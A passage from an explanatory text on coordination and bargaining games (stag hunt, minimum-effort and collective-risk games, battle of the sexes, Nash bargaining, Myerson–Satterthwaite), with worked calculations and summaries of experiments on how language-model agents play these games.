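2. A hunter whose estimate is just below 4 thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower. The other therefore hunts hare with a chance of at least about one half. Waiting is worth about 2 at most, so this hunter also hunts hare.
3. The same reasoning then covers slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 2, where a hare is worth the same as an even chance of a stag.
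4. Hunters with estimates below 0 wait for the stag, and the same argument in reverse extends this upwards to 2.

Each hunter therefore waits when the estimate is below 2 and hunts hare when it is above 2, which is the risk-dominant choice in each case. The argument depends on the estimates being private. If both hunters read x from the same public notice, and each knows that the other has read it, the doubt in step 2 disappears and both equilibria are possible again.

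### The minimum-effort game

In larger groups, one hesitant member can be enough to spoil the hunt. The minimum-effort game, with which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested groups of 14 to 16 students, isolates this problem. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and received in dollars

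0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because going higher alone costs 10 cents a unit and going lower alone reduces the minimum. Everyone gets $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A student who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets $0.10.

Efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72% of the students reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so nobody could lose by choosing 7, the highest level. 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round, so the students had evidently understood the game. But when effort became costly again, 84% dropped to the lowest level within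 five rounds, although they had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest.

Pairs of students with the same payoffs did much better. Among pairs who stayed together, 90% of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Part of the reason is that high effort is less risky with fewer partners. Suppose a student is deciding between 7 and 1 and thinks each of the others will choose 7 with probability q, and otherwise 1. Choosing 7 pays more if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. This requires q to be above 50% with one partner, but above 95% with 15 partners, because q¹⁵ must exceed one half.

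Group size isn't the whole explanation, because students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. Students with a fixed partner could choose a high effort to encourage that partner to do the same in the next round.

The rule for combining efforts also mattered. In a related experiment, pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close each student came to it. Each group's first-round median determined the effort at which it settled. A single low choice barely moves the median, even though it would set the minimum.

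In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes finds that payoff dominance describes the choices in van Huyck and colleagues' games better than risk dominance does, although the results above seem to count against payoff dominance. Goeree and Holt distinguish static theories, which select an equilibrium from the payoffs alone, from dynamic theories of how play changes with experience. Costa-Gomes's finding can be compatible with the earlier results, because many people may begin by aiming for the best equilibrium and then reduce their effort after one careless or cautious member has cost them money.

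A team of AI agents faces the same problem if one poor contribution can ruin a joint product. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a minimum-effort game in which each of ten agents chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the group's minimum effort minus its own. By the same calculation, an agent choosing between 10 and 0 should choose 10 only if it is at least about 93% confident that each of the other nine will do so.

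### Reasoning as a team

The Hi-Lo game removes the danger that makes the stag hunt difficult, yet standard theory still has trouble explaining the obvious choice. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Almost anyone would choose Hi. But a player who looks for the best response to the other's choice learns only that Hi is best if the other chooses Hi, and Lo if the other chooses Lo. Thinking about the other player's reasoning doesn't help, because they have the same difficulty.

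Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people escape this circular reasoning by asking "what should we do?" A player who reasons as a member of a team finds the combination of actions that is best for the team, then does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose Hi, and each can do so without predicting the other's choice.

Standard theory also has several answers. Harsanyi and Selten treat payoff dominance as a principle of rationality, which gives Hi by assumption. Hi is also risk-dominant, since it is the better choice whenever the other player is more than one third likely to choose it. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's dynamics therefore lead to Hi, and a player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both actions as equally likely, will also choose it. Defenders of team reasoning can reply that the last two answers rely on mistakes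 or ignorance, whereas Hi seems right even for two players who have no doubts about each other's competence.

The stag hunt is a better test, because team reasoning recommends stag and risk dominance recommends hare. Team reasoners still have to consider that the other hunter may not reason as they do. Bacharach allowed for this, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let each hunter reason as a team member with probability w, and otherwise hunt hare. If team reasoners wait for the stag, the pair's expected total is

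8w² + 6w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)².

If they hunt hare as well, the total is 4. Waiting is better for the pair when w is above 1/3, so team reasoners need half as much assurance as hunters who think only of themselves. This could help explain why the fixed pairs succeeded in the minimum-effort game. The lower threshold helps less in a group of 16, where the best plan fails if even one member does not take part.

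### The collective-risk game

Some groups must contribute in advance to avoid a shared loss. Researchers introduced the collective-risk game to study this problem in cooperation on climate change. Six players begin with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they privately contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool, then see what everyone gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

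Suppose that the contributions add up to exactly 120 and one player has given x. That player keeps 40 − x. Giving nothing would make the group miss the target and leave the player with 40(1 − p) on average. The player has no reason to switch if

40 − x ≥ 40(1 − p), or x ≤ 40p.

This must be true of all six players, so their contributions cannot exceed 240p in total. They need 120, so p must be at least 1/2, in which case equal contributions of 20 satisfy the condition. If p is below 1/2, no way of dividing the contributions works, and the group does better on average if it contributes nothing and risks the loss. At p = 0.1, for example, players who contribute nothing keep 36 on average, compared with 20 if they reach the target with equal contributions.

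Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium for any p below 1, since one player cannot reach the target alone. When p is above 1/2, the game is therefore a stag hunt for six, in which contributing a fair share is like waiting for the stag. Suppose a player must choose between giving 20 and giving nothing, and thinks that the others will contribute exactly their shares with probability q, and that otherwise the group will miss the target whatever the player does. Contributing is better if q is above (1 − p)/p, which is 2/3 at p = 0.6, as in the stag hunt for two, and only 1/9 at p = 0.9. Cooperation is therefore more valuable and requires less trust when disaster is more likely. When people played the original version, they met the target in half of the games with p = 0.9 but never with p = 0.1.

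### Five models that hardly respond to the risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave this game to five models of the kind a company might use to run many agents. Each model first played with five copies of itself, in ten games at each of eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. The best possible payoff, averaged over these levels, was 25.5 units per agent.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff | Main source of loss |
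|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | paying when the risk is low |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | paying when the risk is low |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | paying when the risk is low |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | stopping in the last round |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | paying far beyond the target |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might reasonably do this, since contributing 20 is safe and a disaster wipes out everything. But four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which neither caution nor concern for the group can justify, because those contributions protect nobody and are lost.

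The prompt was partly responsible for this behaviour. It told agents that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints did not lower any model's contributions, and most models still contributed at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues used neutral language. But when agents were told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Both still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then distinguished low risk from high, contributing 7.7 units at 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9.

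When asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping everything earned more on average, three of the models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna) mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk. However, their contributions stayed almost the same as the risk changed.

Huynh and colleagues also placed one model beside five scripted partners. If the partners always give nothing, the target is out of reach, and if they always give 4, they reach it without help. In both cases the best response is to contribute nothing, and no model did so consistently. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 scripted games, and in all of those the best response was the fair share. An agent might sensibly contribute for a few rounds to learn how its partners behave, but this reason no longer applies once the result is settled. After that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed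 almost nothing, while Qwen and Grok wasted between 8 and 16 units per game. The prompt did not display the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

Qwen's groups failed for a different reason. Its agents usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then almost all gave nothing in the tenth. When a mixed group was one round of fair shares short of the target, Qwen withheld its last contribution 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could still reach it with a Qwen partner because they contributed slightly or greatly more than their share. An exact equal split leaves no room for one agent to fall short, so when the risk is high, contributing a little extra would be a small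 sacrifice for protection against a partner like Qwen.

This affects which models people keep using. Within a group, whoever contributes less always has the higher expected payoff, except when missing the target makes disaster certain. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents tended to copy higher earners, a process related to replicator dynamics. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents could compare themselves with members of other, successful groups. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

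The selection results change if copying depends only weakly on payoffs or if one of the five models is removed, so they are a poor guide to which model would win in a real market. The evidence that contributions barely respond to risk is stronger, at least for these models and this game. It also suggests that fear explains less of the models' failures to cooperate than it does of people's, since most of the models cooperated without assurance, even when they had nothing to protect.

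### Corrupted actions and a chance to look first

Even agents that cooperate readily depend on what their partners do. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran stag hunts among copies of seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main version, five agents chose in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose stag. Stag paid 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare always paid 2. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices. If one of these agents chose stag, the others saw "hare" with a plausible justification, and the game scored the choice as hare.

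The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the simulator reversed one of the five agents' choices, and 12% of the time when it reversed four. Most of this drop comes from the reversals themselves rather than from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses three or more of those choices, at most two remain, too few for the hunt to succeed. If the agents' original choices had counted in the four-reversal case, the hunt would have succeeded 78% of the time.

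The agents did pay attention to one another. An unreversed agent was 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier reports were stag than when none were. A simple rule estimates the chance of success from the share of stag reports so far and picks the action with the higher expected payoff. It matched 83% of the agents' choices, but only about 62% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The test made it relatively easy to choose stag. Stag is better in this version if each of the other agents is at least 39% likely to choose it, so hare isn't risk-dominant. The prompt also told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which is close to telling them to reason as a team. The public reports, which Liu and colleagues describe as corrupted, correctly stated the actions that counted, so an agent that believed them was well informed. The experiment therefore shows what happens when partners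 fail to carry out their intentions, but not how agents would cope with partners who lie about what they are doing.

A player who could check the others' preparations and withdraw in time would need less trust. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, analyses such a procedure for two players, without reference to language models. Each player prepares for stag or hare, gets an imperfect signal of what the other has prepared, and then decides whether to go ahead or start again. The hunt begins only when both choose to go ahead, and every restart slightly reduces the eventual payoff.

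Scouting rules out the hare equilibrium only if there is a small chance that the other player will prepare for stag, perhaps by mistake. A player who is certain that the other will prepare for hare has nothing to look for. Suppose this chance is 5% in each attempt, each restart reduces the payoff by 1%, and the signal is always right. With the payoffs of the original stag hunt, a player who keeps preparing for stag, and goes ahead only when the other has done the same, can expect about 3.4. A player who hunts hare immediately can expect about 2.05. Once both players see this, hare is no longer an equilibrium. Kuhle proves that as signals become more accurate and restarts reduce the payoff less, the probability that both players end up hunting stag approaches 1, even when hare is risk-dominant.

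Scouting works only if restarts reduce the payoff very little and the signal is accurate. If each restart reduces the payoff by 10%, waiting is worth only about 1.4. If the reduction is 1% but the signal is wrong 5% of the time, half of all "stag" signals are false, and waiting is worth about 1.8. Each player must also be able to refuse. If either can force the hunt to begin without losing anything, a cautious player can no longer avoid being caught alone, and both original equilibria return. The procedure would not help Liu and colleagues' most corrupted groups either, because the same agents stay reversed throughout a run, so a restart would produce the same mismatch.

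## Disagreeing over which cooperative outcome to choose

In the battle of the sexes, Holmes and Moriarty can trust each other completely and still fail to meet. Holmes gets 10 if they meet at station A and 7 if they meet at station B, Moriarty gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they miss each other. If they can't talk, each has to guess whether to go to the station he prefers or give way.

### The cost of leaving the choice open

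The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. A player will randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent. If Holmes goes to A with probability p, Moriarty expects 7p from A and 10(1 − p) from B. These are equal when p = 10/17. By the same calculation, Moriarty goes to B with probability 10/17.

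Each therefore goes to his favourite station about 59% of the time. They meet with probability 2 × (10/17) × (7/17), or about 48%, and each has an expected payoff of 70/17, or about 4.1. If one were certain to go to his favourite station, the other could get 7 by meeting him there, so each would rather give way than leave the choice unsettled.

Holmes's probability depends only on Moriarty's payoffs. If meeting at B became worth 20 to Moriarty, Holmes would have to go to A more often, 20/27 of the time, to keep Moriarty indifferent. It is hard to imagine anyone reasoning this way, and in 1973 John Harsanyi offered a more natural interpretation. In his version, each player does what suits him best that day, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about small, private variations in what he wants.

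In chicken, let p be the chance that the other driver yields. Yielding is then worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and insisting is worth 4p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so each driver insists one time in three and they collide one time in nine. Each expects about 2.7, which is better than always giving way to an insistent driver (2) but worse than mutual yielding (3). A worse crash would raise their expected payoff. If a collision gave each driver −7 instead of 0, they would yield nine times in ten, collide one time in a hundred and expect 2.9.

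### Focal points and conventions

Payoffs alone cannot determine which outcome players should choose in a symmetric game, because any reason for Holmes to choose A is equally a reason for Moriarty to choose B. Schelling proposed that people look for an outcome that stands out to both of them for reasons other than the payoffs, which he called a focal point. In one of his informal experiments, two players who could not communicate each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, the first would get $3 and the second $2, and if both chose tails, the reverse. In the first role, 16 of 22 people chose heads, and in the second, 15 of 22 did. Most people in the second role gave up their preferred outcome, apparently because heads usually comes first. Random pairs of players from the two roles would match about 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium for those payoffs.

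Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that salient labels help people coordinate when the players' payoffs are equal, but lose much of their effect when the payoffs differ even slightly.

David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a solution can last once people have found it. He defined a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms and expects the others to, everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do, and a different regularity could have served instead. In one of his examples, a phone call gets cut off and resumes only if one person rings back while the other waits. If the original caller rang back last time, both have a reason to expect it again. Lewis limited his definition to situations where people want roughly the same thing, but precedent can also preserve an outcome that always favours one side.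 If Holmes and Moriarty have always met at A, Moriarty loses 7 by going to B alone, even if he thinks meeting at A is unfair.

Language models can identify, to some extent, what stands out to people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players' only goal was to choose the same answer as each other. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, which is a poor focal point when the order is random. Models matched or outperformed people when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans.

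Aharon and colleagues also used a game with conflicting interests. Two players see a board of disks with various values, and each assigns every disk to either themselves or the other player. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value, and otherwise both lose a fifth of its value. Each disk is therefore a battle of the sexes. A natural focal rule is to give each disk to the nearer player. Against recorded choices by students, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that followed this rule, averaging 28.5 points while the students averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but the students paired with it averaged only 18.8.

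### Taking turns and shared signals

If Holmes and Moriarty play this game repeatedly, they can alternate between the stations and average 8.5 each. They need no threat of punishment, because whoever leaves the pattern spends that round alone. But they have to agree where to start, because if they begin at different stations and both switch every time, they never meet.

A shared signal can produce the same average in a single meeting. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty both see the closing value of a stock index in the evening paper, and both go to A if its last digit is even and to B if it is odd. When the digit is even, Holmes would lose 10 by going to B instead, and Moriarty would lose 7. When it is odd, the losses from switching to A are reversed. Neither therefore wants to depart from the plan, and each expects 8.5, about twice as much as in the mixed equilibrium.

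Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Each player sees a signal that recommends an action, and no player gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. A traffic light is the usual example for chicken. With the payoffs above, a light that is equally likely to favour either driver gives each an average payoff of 3 and prevents every crash.

Private signals can give players higher average payoffs than public ones. In another version of chicken, each driver gets 6 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A traffic light then gives each driver an average of 4.5. A device could instead choose with equal probability among three plans (both yield, only the first yields, only the second yields) and show each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to insist knows that the other will yield, and gets 7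 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Both therefore obey and average 5. The device only gives advice, unlike a mediator who acts for the players.

### Dividing the gains

There are often more than two cooperative outcomes, because the players can divide the gains from cooperation in many ways. Economists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of the set of payoff pairs the players could agree on and a disagreement point, (d₁, d₂), the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises the two best-known solutions.

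John Nash's solution, from 1950, chooses the pair (u₁, u₂) that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions. Its outcome allows no Pareto improvement, it treats players in identical positions identically, and it gives the same result if a player's payoffs are measured on a different scale. The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that removing an unchosen option does not change the outcome.

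Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped the fourth condition in 1975. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain from any acceptable agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose Bill and Rose can share 100 hours on a machine and get nothing if they fail to agree. An hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, but Rose has only 50 hours of work. The Nash solution maximises Bill's hours times Rose's, which gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution divides the time in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 hours for Bill and 50 for Rose, so Bill gets about 67 hours and Rose about 33. If Rose had 100 hours of work, both rules would give them 50 each. Having less work reduces her share by about 17 hours under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule but doesn't change it under Nash's, because it only removes divisions that the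 Nash solution would not have selected.

Nash's solution can also, strangely, leave a player worse off when the available outcomes improve for her. Suppose the best compromise gives Bill and Rose 75 each, while either could have 100 if the other got nothing. Then a new option appears that gives Bill 100 and Rose 70. If lotteries between outcomes are allowed, Rose can now get at least as much as before for any given payoff to Bill. Yet the product of their payoffs is 7,000 at the new option and 5,625 at the old compromise, so the Nash solution lowers her payoff from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each of them about 77.

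*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) concludes that the Nash solution may be a good focal point for parties who need to compromise. This is plausible if both parties know the Nash solution and agree on the disagreement point. But if Bill could get 40 hours of machine time elsewhere, the Nash solution would give him 70 hours and leave Rose 30, so he has good reason to exaggerate his alternatives.

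In the Nash demand game, each player names a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Affonso found that language models from different developers demanded between 32% and 51% of the whole on average when playing each other. How often a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded. Low demands avoid conflict but can leave part of the whole unclaimed. If two agents each ask for 40%, for example, neither gets the remaining 20%.

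### When two fair rules collide

Players who all want to be fair can still fail to agree. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) show this with an asymmetric battle of the sexes in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Meeting at A now gives Holmes 4 and Moriarty 1, meeting at B gives each 2, and missing each other gives both nothing.

| Rule | Choice | Holmes | Moriarty |
|---|---|---|---|
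| Maximise the total | A | 4 | 1 |
| Maximise the smaller payoff | B | 2 | 2 |
| Nash; Kalai–Smorodinsky | shared fair coin | 3 | 1.5 |

All these rules are impartial: they would judge an outcome the same way if the players swapped places. Suppose Holmes sends an agent that maximises the total payoff and Moriarty sends one that maximises the smaller payoff. The agents go to different stations, and both principals get nothing. The same thing happens if the agents exchange rules, even though each then heads for the station that the other principal prefers, so more generosity would not help.

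Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It need not arise in the symmetric game, where every impartial rule selects a fair coin flip if the players can share one. In asymmetric games, impartiality can still exclude some outcomes, but it doesn't reduce the reasonable ones to one. For example, no impartial rule would choose payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10).

They then trained learning programs, which were not language models, to cooperate in four simulated games. Programs trained separately usually cooperated when paired in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In asymmetric bargaining games, they did somewhat worse if they followed the same fairness rule and much worse if they followed different ones. Some programs treated a partner's attempt at a fairer division as defection and punished it.

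One remedy is to give an agent a list of several acceptable rules. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different acceptable rule, and if so it picks again from its list. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, agents with such lists failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either rule follows the preferred rule of a partner that accepts only one. Each principal therefore has a reason to send an inflexible agent, just as a driver in chicken gains by being the first to commit to not swerving. If both principals do this, their agents get nothing.

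### Language models that don't take turns

People who play the battle of the sexes repeatedly often learn to alternate. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would do the same over ten rounds with Holmes and Moriarty's original payoffs. The models, which were old by the time the paper appeared, were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

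GPT-4 played against a script that alternated between the options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so it matched the script in only five. It earned 50 points but would have earned 85 by following the pattern, so selfishness can't explain its choices. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the cover story and the payoffs, and GPT-4 still did not alternate.

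GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the script's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards, or from the third if the prompt described the game as one between two other players. When they then had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in the fifth round and matched the script 80% of the time, which is worth 71 points. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher in the battle of the sexes than those who played against ordinary GPT-4.

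Predicting the next move works well against a scripted partner because the pattern already exists. Two agents that both wait to discover a pattern may never start one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, agents that predict the next move and respond to it eventually settle close to an equilibrium of the single round. Patterns that depend on future payoffs generally require agents to infer the partner's whole strategy and plan ahead. Simulations with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games support this distinction.

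Other newer results vary by model. In the repeated battle of the sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the last round, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. Affonso reports coordination rates from 62% to 85% across 25 models, some newer than these. But that score pools six games, including stag hunts and matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, so it is weak evidence about battle of the sexes. A high coordination rate also doesn't show that players take turns, since they could reach it by always settling on the same player's favourite.

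Even agents that alternate regularly may not be taking turns. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a ten-round version of chicken in which the agents could not exchange messages. Both agents switched actions every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents and in 526 of 599 pairs of agents based on Granite, IBM's model family. But in 88% of those Qwen pairs and 80% of those Granite pairs, both agents took the same action in each round, yielding together in one and insisting together in the next. With the chicken payoffs used earlier, this would average 1.5 per round, half as much as taking turns. The agents switched almost as regularly in a harmony game, where steady cooperation is best, so they seem to have alternated out of habit, whatever the game.

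### Agents competing for limited capacity

When a resource can serve only some of its users, the game resembles chicken with more players. Everyone gains if the right number give way, but each would prefer to be served. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied groups of three or four language-model agents that decided every round whether to request a unit from a supply with a capacity of one or two. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and the total stayed within capacity, or if it abstained while the others overloaded the supply. Otherwise it scored −1. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models.

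With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5, overloaded the supply in 53.8% of rounds. Groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5%. Four agents deciding by fair coin tosses would overload it in 31.25%.

Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents did worse than chance, but tossing a coin is a demanding standard because the scoring favours requests. Requesting scores +1 if at most one of the other three agents requests, while abstaining scores +1 only if all three request. If the others toss coins, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, so an agent trying to maximise its own score, as it was instructed to do, should always request. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent requests a unit about 65% of the time and the supply overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore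 behaved much as self-interested players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Taking turns in pairs would have prevented every overload and given an average score of 0, compared with about −0.44 in the equilibrium.

The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts, which had large effects. In groups of three with a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

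The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with their data on individual agents. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to request a unit, so at that rate the average agent would take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models belong to a cluster whose members took part in one in 20.6% of rounds on average.

Overload rates also don't show that some agents gave way too often. About a quarter of the agents in the 43 runs requested a unit in only 20% of rounds on average. Their longest spells without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds.

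## Bargaining breakdown from private information and rival commitments

A seller can get $40 for a used chair from a furniture shop, and a buyer can get a similar chair there for $120. Both do better if they trade with each other at any price between $40 and $120. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents bargained over this chair 38,612 times, and 32% of the negotiations ended without a sale.

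Bargaining theory gives two reasons why even rational traders can fail in this way. Each side may hide what a deal is worth to it, or each may commit itself to terms that the other has ruled out.

### What hidden values cost

A buyer who would pay $120 has a reason to claim that he can't go above $80, and a seller who would accept $40 has a reason to ask for $110. If both exaggerate, they may wrongly conclude that no deal is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no way of organising the negotiation can fully prevent this. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object, under three conditions:

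- Each trader knows their own value for the object but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two values are independent.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within them is possible, so it is uncertain beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile.
- An extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not they end up with the object.

No procedure can then have all of these properties:

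- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.
- Each trader does best to be honest if the other is honest.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever their value.
- No outsider has to add money.

The honesty requirement does not narrow the theorem's scope. If traders shade their bids in some other procedure, a device could collect their honest values and shade the bids for them in the same way. The theorem therefore covers haggling and auctions. It also covers negotiation through honest software agents, because a principal can still give an honest agent a false limit.

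Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are independent and each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer has no reason to understate v if the price he pays doesn't depend on what he reports. He must therefore pay c, the lowest buyer value at which the trade is still worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive v. Every trade then needs a subsidy of v − c, the entire gain from the trade. The subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting, and no scheme with a smaller average subsidy can guarantee efficient trade, truthful reporting and voluntary participation.

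Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure called a double auction in 1983. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. As *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* recounts, uniformly distributed values allow an equilibrium in which both prices are linear in the traders' values:

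- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4

The seller's asking prices are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises a bid of b slightly, he wins a few extra trades, each worth v − b to him. But he also pays half of the increase in every trade he would have made anyway, where the asking price is between 1/4 and b. These effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, and solving for b gives the formula above. The seller's formula follows the same way.

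The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value, v, is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's, c. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. If the buyer's value were 0.7, he would bid 0.55 and they would trade at about 0.53.

A trade is worthwhile in half of all meetings but takes place in only 9/32 of them, so 44% of worthwhile trades fail. The trades that fail are those with the least to gain, so the realised gains still average 9/64 per meeting out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%.

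No other procedure does better with these values. Academia Sinica's *Auction and Mechanism Design* derives from the theorem's conditions that v must exceed c by an average of at least 1/2 among trades that go through. If every worthwhile trade went through, the average difference would be only 1/3. Excluding trades with a difference below 1/4 raises the average to 1/2.

The double auction also has worse equilibria. If traders name a price of 1/2 whenever they can accept it and otherwise make sure not to trade, they realise 75% of the possible gains. If buyers always bid 0 and sellers always ask 1, nobody trades, and no trader can do better by changing strategy alone. The traders therefore also face a problem of equilibrium selection.

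The theorem has limits. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above $60 and the seller's is below it, a fixed price of $60 always lets them trade at a gain to both. The inefficiency also shrinks as more buyers and sellers join the market. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about the value of an extra dollar and find that efficient trade is then usually possible if traders' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. The 84% ceiling also assumes that traders play equilibrium strategies, which language-model agents may not do, as *Agentic markets* points out. Agents that shade their prices less would complete more trades, but other principals could take advantage of them by using agents that shade more.

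### Binding oneself first

Bargaining can fail even when both sides are open about their values. Suppose the buyer and seller of the chair each know the other's alternative. The buyer can sign a contract with a third party that makes him forfeit $100 if he pays more than $50. The seller must then choose between $50 from him and $40 from the shop, so she accepts $50. But if she has meanwhile signed a similar contract that penalizes her for accepting less than $110, they cannot trade.

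In chicken, if one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must choose between yielding, for a payoff of 2, and crashing, for 0. The other driver yields, and the first gets 4. Schelling used examples like this to argue that bargaining power often comes from being unable to back down.

But both drivers can do this. Suppose each must decide simultaneously whether to commit to insisting. If neither does, they play ordinary chicken, whose mixed equilibrium gives each an expected payoff of about 2.7.

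| | Bind | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind** | 0, 0 | **4, 2** |
| **Wait** | **2, 4** | 2.7, 2.7 |

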